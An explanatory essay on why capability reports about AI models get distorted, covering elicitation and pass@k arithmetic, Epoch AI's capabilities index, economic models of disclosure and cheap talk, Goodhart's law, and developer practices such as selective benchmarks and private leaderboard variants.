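# Incentives against honest reporting of AI capabilities

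## What counts as an honest report of what an AI system can do?

Claims about what AI can do come from companies that build, sell or use it, and from consultants, journalists, academics and campaigners. Any of them can have a reason to make a system look stronger or weaker than it is, often depending on the audience. A developer may want to impress customers with a product without worrying regulators about it. Some of these parties distort what they report, while others make mistakes, or report accurately and are accused of distortion anyway. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how people measure AI.

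A *model* is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, code or images, that produces an output when given an input. Most people use a model inside other software, called a scaffold, which lets the model search the web, run programs or take many steps in a row. A *capability claim* is a statement about what a model, or a system around it, can do.

Most numerical capability claims rest on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The research organisation Epoch AI runs one called FrontierMath, with 338 problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the benchmark's hardest part, gives the rules. The model may reason at length and run short Python programs. It has to submit a function that returns the answer, and the session ends after a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads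 and writes). The model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. The same model may get a different score if any of these rules change.

### The same model under different conditions

*Elicitation* is how a tester draws out a model's best performance, through the choice of prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. Its effect can be large. In 2025 data from Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems without extended thinking and 78% with it. The first score is close to GPT-4.1's, and the second is close to GPT-5 mini's. Scaffolds matter too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of software bugs under light elicitation and 62.2% under heavy elicitation.

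There is no standard correction for a test's token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports tests that allowed far more tokens than published ones usually do. Raising the limit on FrontierMath from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 points on average. A larger budget added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, which is help a real user would lack,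 and 8.3 points when it did not.

A capability claim therefore has no definite meaning without its test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag* that without the settings, such a claim only describes a testing configuration. The model's scores of 36% and 78% do not conflict here, because they measure its performance under different conditions.

### Thirty per cent and ninety-seven per cent

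The number of attempts is the condition with the simplest arithmetic. Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts. It fails on the other 70%, and if the attempts are independent, it fails ten times in a row with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%. So it solves the task at least once in ten attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

Researchers write the 30% as pass@1 and the 97% as pass@10. Pass^10 is the chance that all ten attempts succeed, which here is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million.

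All of these figures are true. Which one matters depends mostly on whether somebody can easily recognise the successful attempt, and on how much harm the failures do. Someone trying to break into a server knows at once when an attack has worked, and nine failures may do them little harm, but every failure is a problem for a hotel that lets a model change guests' bookings. A salesperson or a campaigner warning about hacking would therefore prefer to quote the 97%, while a sceptic, or a developer who wants a regulator to worry less, would prefer the 30%.

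In real tests too, a model's score can depend heavily on how repeated attempts are counted. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, twenty times, and checked whether the right records had changed. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52% of single attempts, solved 89% of the tasks at least once, and solved 11% all twenty times. The choice of figure also changes comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points on single attempts (66.5% against 57.4%) and by 30 points on tasks solved every time.

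These results differ from what the simple formula predicts. If the model had a 52% chance on every task, twenty tries would have solved almost all of the tasks at least once and almost none of them every time. But a model may always solve some tasks and never solve others. In the extreme case, a model that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest scores 30% whether it gets one attempt or ten. So when the 30% is an average over a benchmark, the true pass@10 can be anywhere from 30% to the formula's 97%. Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason. In an experiment on following many instructions at once, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that five tries produced about two-fifths of the gain that independence predicts, because the models kept repeating the same failure. Outsiders can't reliably calculate one figure from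 the other, so the tester has to publish both or, better, the number of successes on each task.

Claims that a model *cannot* do something need the same care. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that zero successes in a test do not prove that the chance of success is zero. A model that succeeds one time in twenty will fail twenty attempts in a row about 36% of the time. Evaluations often use fewer attempts than that. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only a pass@1 figure, too often from a single run, and seldom state the number of runs.

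Developers collect such results in a *system card*, a document reporting a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. Even in system cards, they count successes in different ways. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled published hacking results from sources that included OpenAI system cards, which used pass@1 for one benchmark, pass@12 for another and pass@16 for a third. These percentages are not directly comparable, though allowing several attempts is legitimate because an attacker can retry.

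### Five ways to mislead

A report on the 30% model can go wrong in several ways. The developer would be making a false statement if it wrote that the model succeeds on 97% of *single* attempts, knowing that this is untrue. Describing this task accurately but omitting nine others on which the model did badly would be selective disclosure (economists have formal models of when such silence is advantageous). Printing "97%" without mentioning the ten attempts leaves a test condition unstated. Concluding from one bookkeeping task that the model can replace accountants, or from its failures that "AI can't do accounts", makes a claim wider than its evidence. The developer could also make an honest mistake, such as publishing 20% in good faith because a bug in the scoring program marked right answers wrong.

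Intent to deceive distinguishes a knowing falsehood from an honest mistake. Readers usually can't tell from the text alone whether selective disclosure, unstated conditions or overbroad claims were meant to deceive. For example, a company may omit a result to hide it or because it ran out of space.

Early in 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post that compared the two figures, treats them as a sign of how much elicitation matters. Both figures could be accurate. OpenAI had disclosed the Python tool and the single attempt, but readers still could not explain the threefold gap. OpenAI made a more useful claim when it launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, reporting both the model's score on a test of computer use, 72.6%,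 and the time it took, roughly 40 minutes per task. Buyers can at least use that information, though OpenAI still chose which benchmark to show.

Overbroad claims often become broader as people repeat them. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented but recognisable case in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The researchers measured what they say they measured, but a doctor who reads the headline still forms a belief about systems the study didn't test. A conclusion about "AI" in general drawn from tests of particular models is a *class-level claim*.

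FrontierMath also provides a large example of an honest mistake. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI had estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version in June addressed errors in 42%. Errors in an answer key mostly cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so the old scores probably understated the ability of every model, including those of OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. A smaller example comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), whose main negative result was that extra training lowered models' common-sense accuracy by 3 points, with a drop in all 12 trained versions. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and accepted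 only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim.

A single wrong number is weak evidence that the speaker meant to mislead. A series of errors that all favour the speaker is stronger evidence, and so is a refusal to correct them once someone has pointed them out. Besides avoiding false statements, an honest speaker should let the reader work out what each number measures and disclose any results that would change the reader's conclusion.

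### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Once the best models score near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and a benchmark hard enough for new models gives old ones zero. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is an attempt to combine many short-lived benchmarks into a single long-lasting scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, borrowing from the statistics of school examinations. If enough pupils sit two exams, an examiner can work out which exam is harder, and can then compare pupils who sat only one of them.

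Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the expected scores match the observed ones as closely as possible. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

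An ECI of 150 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other ECI scores. On two benchmarks of equal difficulty, an increase from 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. Epoch AI estimates that the leading ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so ten points represents eight or nine months of progress at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, when the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the testing group METR, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete.

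Small gaps between scores mean much less. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had set a new record by beating GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. Epoch AI's later estimates were 162.5 and 161.7, with 90% intervals of about 159 to 166 and 159 to 165. The true order could easily be the reverse, and the gap represents only about three weeks of progress at the usual pace.

The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models and uses each model's highest score across settings on each benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, so it reflects a model's best performance more than its everyday performance. Some scores come from developers, who may have picked flattering ones, so Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train with particular benchmarks in mind, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of openly downloadable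 models do this more. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture capability. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, paid for that paper and supplied two of its five authors, though Epoch AI's *Overview* states that Epoch AI holds full rights over the index. The index is good enough for broad comparisons, such as Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of how far academic tests trail the best available models, but it is close to useless for deciding whether a model can process refunds.

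### Who bears the cost of a wrong report

Customers are the first to be affected when a report overstates what an AI system can do. A firm that buys a refund agent because of the 89% in Li and colleagues' test, when its business needs the other 11%, will find out fairly quickly from complaints. If the report understates what the agent can do, the firm keeps paying for work that software could do, and it may never notice, since people don't usually test products they believe are useless. In general, understatements take longer to discover than overstatements because they discourage the use that would reveal them.

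Inflated reports lead investors to fund companies that cannot deliver, and deflated reports lead them to pass over companies that can. Workers have more at stake and are less able to check the reports. An employer may cut jobs because it believes a system has abilities it lacks, or a student may abandon a trade that was never under threat. People who hear for years that the technology is hype lose time they could have spent preparing. Inaccurate figures also lead researchers to build on tools that fail or drop methods that would have worked.

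For regulators, underestimating a model's abilities is usually the more dangerous error. Laws and company policies increasingly rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which extra safeguards or limits apply. If a model stays below a threshold only because the tester gave it a small token budget, the safeguards stay off, while anyone with more money to spend can get the stronger performance. McFadyen and colleagues therefore ask for results across a range of budgets, especially where safety or policy depends on them. Exaggeration is also a problem for regulators, because they restrict a harmless product and fewer people believe the next warning.

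## Why would someone who knows the truth not report it?

Most of the harm from a wrong report falls on customers, workers and regulators, so the person who made it may still gain from it. But an audience that knows this can be skeptical of the report. Economists have worked out how far such skepticism forces people to tell the truth, mostly by studying sellers who know more than their buyers. It depends on whether the audience can check a claim and whether it knows there is anything to check.

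### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who may keep quiet but can't lie without being caught, because anyone can check a statement for free after the sale. In one example, the seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. So every seller with any apples does best by revealing the true number.

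Test results work the same way. In the Stanford lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets*, Smith gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 show their grades, the rest average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by showing theirs too. Once they do, the average among the remaining students falls to 2.45, and more of them show their grades. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it stops only at the bottom. Whatever value the audience assigns to people who stay silent, everyone above that value discloses, so those who remain silent are worth less than the audience assumed.

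*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gets the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and faces a buyer who can tell when something is being withheld. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". If the buyer can take in only a few results, the salesman reports the most favourable ones.

Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary when disclosure costs nothing, but told readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution". The argument needs claims specific enough for a third party to check, such as a number of apples. A doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" fails this test because nobody knows what "best" means. The claim that an AI model "reasons like an expert" has the same problem, while "solved 52% of these 507 tasks in one attempt" is easier to check.

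Unravelling can also stop early if disclosure is expensive. A developer may have to pay for careful testing, or may help a competitor by publishing details. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs $c$ on the same scale. Smith's condition for the cutoff $T$, below which people stay silent, is

$$T - c = E[x \mid x \le T].$$

The right-hand side is the average quality of those below the cutoff, here $T/2$, so $T = 2c$. With a cost of 0.1, everyone with quality below 0.2 therefore stays silent. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that if disastrous outcomes are common enough, silence can look so bad that everyone discloses despite the cost.

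Another exception, studied in *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), arises when the audience chooses among a few actions, such as yes or no, and can't adjust finely to what it learns. Suppose a firm will buy any refund agent with an expected quality above 0.4. If all sellers stay silent, the expected quality is 0.5 and the firm buys. The seller of an excellent agent gains nothing by proving its quality, so the firm can't infer anything from silence. A regulator who only wants to know whether a model is above or below a capability threshold may have the same problem.

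### When nobody knows whether a test exists

The apple seller obviously knows how many apples are in the box, but outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has tested its model on a particular task. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has any. Someone with bad news can then stay silent and pass for someone with no news, because people with no news can't prove that they have none.

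Take refund agents again, with quality equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having a test result. Developers with a result below some cutoff $T$ keep quiet. The silent group then contains all the developers without a result, whose agents average 0.5, and the developers with bad results, whose agents average $T/2$. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so $T$ has to equal the average quality of the silent group:

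$$T = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times T \times T/2}{0.5 + 0.5\,T}.$$

This simplifies to $T^2 + 2T - 1 = 0$, which gives $T = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41.

Of 1,000 developers, about 500 would have no result and another 207 would be hiding a bad one. Buyers value the agents of all 707 at 0.41. That is correct on average, so buyers don't overpay overall. But they overpay for an agent with a hidden result of 0.1, and they underpay for a typical untested agent because other developers are hiding bad results.

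A developer withholds less when its audience is more confident that it has a result. If the chance that it has one rises from 50% to 90%, the cutoff falls from 0.41 to 0.24, and at 99% it is 0.09. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) finds a similar pattern when some investors learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to know, the less the firm withholds. Publishing a list of the tests a developer ran, even without scores, would therefore put pressure on it to reveal the scores.

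Bad news from outside also makes silence less attractive. A developer with a score of 0.3 prefers to stay silent while buyers assume 0.41. If a report from an independent tester lowers that assumption to 0.2, the developer will want to disclose its score. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest using this to catch managers who have withheld information. Managers who respond to bad news by revealing that things are not as bad as investors feared probably had the information earlier. With AI, one would also have to check when the test was run, since a developer can run a new one in response to criticism.

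Penalties for withholding information can make people less likely to disclose it. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who, if caught withholding information, must compensate the buyer in proportion to the overpayment. Over a wide range of conditions, larger damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers know they may receive compensation, so they pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more profitable. But a fixed fine paid to a regulator wouldn't raise the price that buyers offer, and it would make withholding less attractive.

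### Claims that nobody can check

In the cases so far, the speaker could keep quiet but not lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what happens when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the audience can't check it. Economists call this *cheap talk*. It can still convey information as long as the speaker and the audience want roughly the same thing.

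The standard example again has a true quality between 0 and 1. The audience wants to act on the true value, and the speaker wants it to act on the true value plus a *bias*, $b$. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they want. Slides from Duke University (2025) give the case of a manager who wants to invest more than shareholders would, perhaps to run a larger company. For an AI developer, a bias of 0.1 could mean wanting investors to believe that a product of quality 0.5 has quality 0.6.

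Exact figures can't survive here. If investors believed them, the developer would report 0.6 instead of 0.5. Investors who expected this would subtract 0.1, and then the developer would add 0.2. But vague statements can be credible. Suppose the developer has only two messages, "below $t$" and "above $t$". Investors respond to the first by assuming $t/2$, the middle of the lower range, and to the second by assuming $(1+t)/2$. A developer exactly at $t$ has to be indifferent between the two, so the value it wants, $t + b$, must be halfway between them:

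$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the credible messages are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which investors read as 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at 0.2 would like investors to believe 0.3. It could exaggerate only by reporting "above 0.3", but 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so the developer does better by telling the truth.

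A third message is impossible at this bias. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, slides from an MIT course, derives a rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Three ranges would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but only 1 is available. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the cutoff disappears and no message conveys any information. At a bias of 0.01, the same rule allows seven messages. Lower ranges are always narrower, so someone known to exaggerate can describe a weak product more precisely than a strong one.

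The developer loses from this too. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.010 if investors could rely on it to tell the exact truth. It would therefore be better off if it could commit to honesty in advance. But investors know it will be tempted to exaggerate once it knows its result, so they can't rely on what it reports.

A seller's comparison of its products can be credible even when its praise for them is not. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and only wants the customer to buy either one. Saying that both are excellent would achieve nothing. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a vendor might give decent advice about which of its AI models suits a task, even if it is a poor guide to whether any of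 them can do it.

Sellers can also accept some of the risk. Grossman's paper covers products whose quality is hard to verify but whose failures are easy to see. A lawyer who can't prove competence can still say "Pay me $1,000 if I lose and $10,000 if I win." Buyers then suspect a seller who refuses a full warranty, just as they suspect one who stays silent. The seller of a refund agent could charge only for refunds it handles correctly. (Scoring rules for forecasts also tie rewards to later outcomes.) Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often.

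Most real capability claims fall between easily verified claims and cheap talk. An outsider could check them with some effort, and a false one might eventually hurt the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this case, where people can lie but face a penalty for it.

### When the score becomes the goal

All of these theories take quality as given and concern whether the speaker will reveal it. A developer can also change what a published number measures. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known as the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

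Suppose one AI model would score 60 on a benchmark and another 50, and that these scores fairly reflect how useful the models are at work. The second model's developer then trains it on many problems that resemble the benchmark, which raises its score by 15 points without making it more useful. The published scores are now 60 and 65. Both are accurate, and anyone can reproduce them, but a buyer who relies on them chooses the worse model. If both developers had gained 15 points this way, the ranking would still be correct, but both scores would overstate how useful the models are.

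Nobody in this example withholds or misstates a result, so unravelling would not help. It would get every score disclosed, but the scores would still become less informative. Training on problems that resemble a benchmark may still teach a skill that people need, and one has to test the model on different tasks to find out.

### Who pays for accuracy

People also check AI capabilities less often than the benefits would justify. Suppose a careful test of a refund agent costs $50,000 and would save each of 200 potential buyers $1,000. Together they would save $200,000, but no single buyer would pay for the test, and each would prefer that another did. This is the *free-rider problem*, which arises because people can use an accurate report without paying for it.

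A developer that publishes its failures task by task helps buyers understand the whole class of products, including its rivals'. But it pays for the testing, and its rivals' salespeople can quote the failures. Grossman mentions "important externalities" (effects on people outside the transaction) where search or disclosure is costly. Smith points out that a disclosure that is pure waste to the firm may benefit others.

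A claim can therefore go unchecked even when checking it would take little effort relative to its importance. Someone will check it only if their own stake justifies the effort. A hotel chain about to spend millions on a booking agent will probably run a trial, while a newspaper reader has no reason to spend an afternoon testing a headline.

### Two predictions

These theories lead to two testable predictions about AI claims. The first is that **the same speaker will shade claims differently for different audiences**. The bias in cheap talk comes from how the audience can help or harm the speaker. Suppose a developer wants investors to believe its product is 0.1 more capable than it is, and a regulator to believe it is 0.1 less capable. If the developer talks to each privately, the credible messages to investors are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and by the same calculation those to the regulator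 are "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". If the true value is 0.5, the developer tells investors "above 0.3" and the regulator "below 0.7". Both statements are true, but investors act on an estimate of 0.65 and the regulator on an estimate of 0.35.

This changes when the developer must give both audiences the same message. If it cares about them equally, exaggeration loses as much with one as it gains with the other, so it does best by reporting exactly 0.5. If it cares more about investors, some of the bias returns. Other things being equal, a document that both customers and regulators read should therefore be more trustworthy than a private briefing to either.

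When a speaker can withhold information but not lie, a second audience can lead it to disclose less. Smith summarises work by Wagenhofer (1990) on firms that want to impress investors but fear that good news will provoke another party into harming them, for example by entering their market. In some cases the firm discloses only moderate results, hiding bad ones from investors and very good ones from the other party. Similarly, an AI developer that wants to impress investors but fears a regulator might publish only its middling results on hacking tests.

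A test of the first prediction has to compare one speaker's statements about the same system, made at about the same time and on the same measure. Otherwise a harmless difference can look like shading the truth. For example, an honest developer might quote pass@10 to a security team and pass^10 to a hotel.

The second prediction is that **there will be less distortion where claims are easier to check**. Disclosure is complete when checking takes no effort, and claims become cheap talk when checking is impossible. Dye's cutoff also falls steadily as the audience becomes surer that a result exists. So claims about a released model that any customer can try should be more accurate than claims about an unreleased model, or about how much time AI saves inside a company. This prediction covers only the literal claim. Because of Goodhart's law, a model may really have scored 65 on a benchmark but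 lack the ability that readers infer from the score.

Comparing the accuracy of easy-to-check and hard-to-check claims could still mislead, because speakers partly choose which claims to make checkable. A developer with a good product has more reason to let outsiders test it, so checkable claims may be more accurate even if checks have no effect on honesty. Better evidence would come from a change the speaker didn't choose, such as an outsider gaining access to a previously closed system.

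### What the theories leave out

Reputation is the most obvious factor that the classical theories omit. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never deal again, to make the case for withholding as strong as possible. Real managers often volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises in managers' earnings forecasts, which the classical theories would rule out. They explain these by assuming that the cost of disclosure varies between firms in ways outsiders can't see. Smith's suggested reasons include wanting to be known as forthcoming and fearing lawsuits over late disclosure. Repeat business should restrain AI developers too, but only if someone eventually finds out the truth. Understatements usually take longer to discover than overstatements, so reputation is probably a weaker check on them.

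The theories also assume that speakers know the truth. But an engineer may sincerely overrate a system after working on it for three years, and a critic who has spent that long warning about hype may sincerely underrate it. A company may also hire enthusiasts and so exaggerate without any employee hiding anything. The first prediction helps separate sincere mistakes from strategic ones, because someone who is sincerely mistaken should make the same mistake in front of every audience, whereas a strategic speaker should adjust. The test is imperfect, since people can come to believe whatever suits the audience they deal with most.

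Audiences in these theories are also more suspicious than many real ones. Unravelling depends on readers noticing that a result is missing and assuming the worst. A reader who doesn't know which benchmarks a developer normally reports can't notice that one is missing, so the developer loses nothing with that reader by leaving one out.

Finally, most of the results above concern a single speaker, but many speakers make claims about AI. Competition should help, because a rival can point out what a developer left out. Wolitzky shows that two advisers can keep each other completely honest if the decision-maker responds to any disagreement with an action that both of them dislike, though he notes that this is not necessarily realistic. But two developers may correct each other's claims about whose model is better and still share an interest in persuading investors that AI in general is about to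 become very profitable, so their agreement on that question counts for much less.

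## How do developers make their models look stronger than they are?

The rivals who could expose a developer's omissions want high scores too. Topping a leaderboard can help a company win customers and hire engineers and researchers, as the journalist Forlini notes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It can also attract money, and in 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores on a single leaderboard, according to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

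Developers can raise a published score without improving the model, and most ways of doing so don't require a false statement. In the 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan judged that outright fraud was rare and that specific claims about benchmark scores were "almost always correct". The misleading part was usually the headline that a company based on those claims.

### Choosing the benchmarks, the settings and the rivals

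Developers can make a model look stronger by reporting only the benchmarks on which it does well. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in a single release. Some of these are specialised tests that rivals had no reason to run, so the figures don't prove cherry-picking. But there is hardly a standard list of benchmarks, so readers can't easily notice when a developer leaves out a poor result.

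Developers can also raise a model's score through their choice of test settings. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave the model 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. The benchmark's creator, the Arc Prize Foundation, measured 99.9% with an especially powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one, Forlini reports. OpenAI did disclose that its scores were the maximum at any effort level. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the scaffold alone moved one model's score by up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The best scaffold is the right choice for finding the limit of what a model can do, while a standard one is better for comparing models. A score from the best scaffold can mislead when a developer uses it to compare models.

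In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It had prompted the model to reason step by step, but compared the result with rivals' scores obtained without such prompting. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 percentage points to 0.4. Anthropic had also made a flattering comparison that year, between Opus and the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. Chan didn't think Anthropic's choice was unreasonable, and from experience rated Opus slightly above the whole GPT-4 family.

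Developers can also change the scores they report for rivals during a launch. OpenAI's first version of the Astra announcement gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on the hardest part of FrontierMath. OpenAI changed this to 78% about three hours later and to 83% the next day, while Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Other changes helped Anthropic, whose models gained up to 1.9 points on a medical benchmark. OpenAI said it was fixing the numbers to give its best estimates, and most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Since the changes went both ways and OpenAI reversed some of those that favoured it, they are weak evidence of an intent to mislead.

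They are better evidence of how little some of these numbers can bear. All the FrontierMath percentages above match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, so Fable's ten-point drop was probably four problems. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 83% on 41 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 94%. Announcements that omit such intervals encourage readers to treat every lead as real. OpenAI even replaced Astra's coding score of 57.7% with 57.9%.

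### The Llama 4 that voters liked

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, works differently from an exam. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with score $A$ beats one with score $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(A-B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 15 points about 52%.

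In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduces, said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena. That version ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the version Meta released came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The experimental version dropped to fifth once the Arena adjusted for features such as length and formatting, so some of its appeal came from presentation.

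LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to suit human preferences. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. But Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account calls for some caution because he was leaving to found a competing company, but the two rankings support it. Meta's sentence about the experimental version was literally true, but a customer who chose Maverick because of it still got a model that ranked thirty places lower.

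### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test several unreleased variants on the Arena leaderboard under anonymous names, see the scores, and publish only the score of the model they released. The paper combined data on about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

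To identify who made the anonymous models, the researchers repeatedly asked the models who had built them. TechCrunch noted that this method isn't foolproof, but also reported a co-author's statement that LMArena hadn't disputed the preliminary findings. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the Arena. They disclosed this and said the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

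Private testing raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and picking the highest score tends to pick a lucky error. Suppose the standard error is 10 points and the errors follow a normal distribution. If $q$ is the chance that one error falls below some value, the chance that ten independent errors all do is $q^{10}$. This equals one half when

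$$q = 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933,$$

and 93.3% of normal errors fall below 1.5 standard errors. So half the time, the best of ten equal variants will look at least 15 points too good. For 27 variants, the same calculation gives just under 20 points. The averages are slightly higher, at 15.4 and 20.0.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena by submitting the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. LMArena is right about the noise, since intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error near 10, and two identical models measured that imprecisely will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit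 that noise by publishing the higher score, so the reply doesn't answer the objection.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena objected that this number depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differ. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the bias shrinks to zero as new users vote on the released model.

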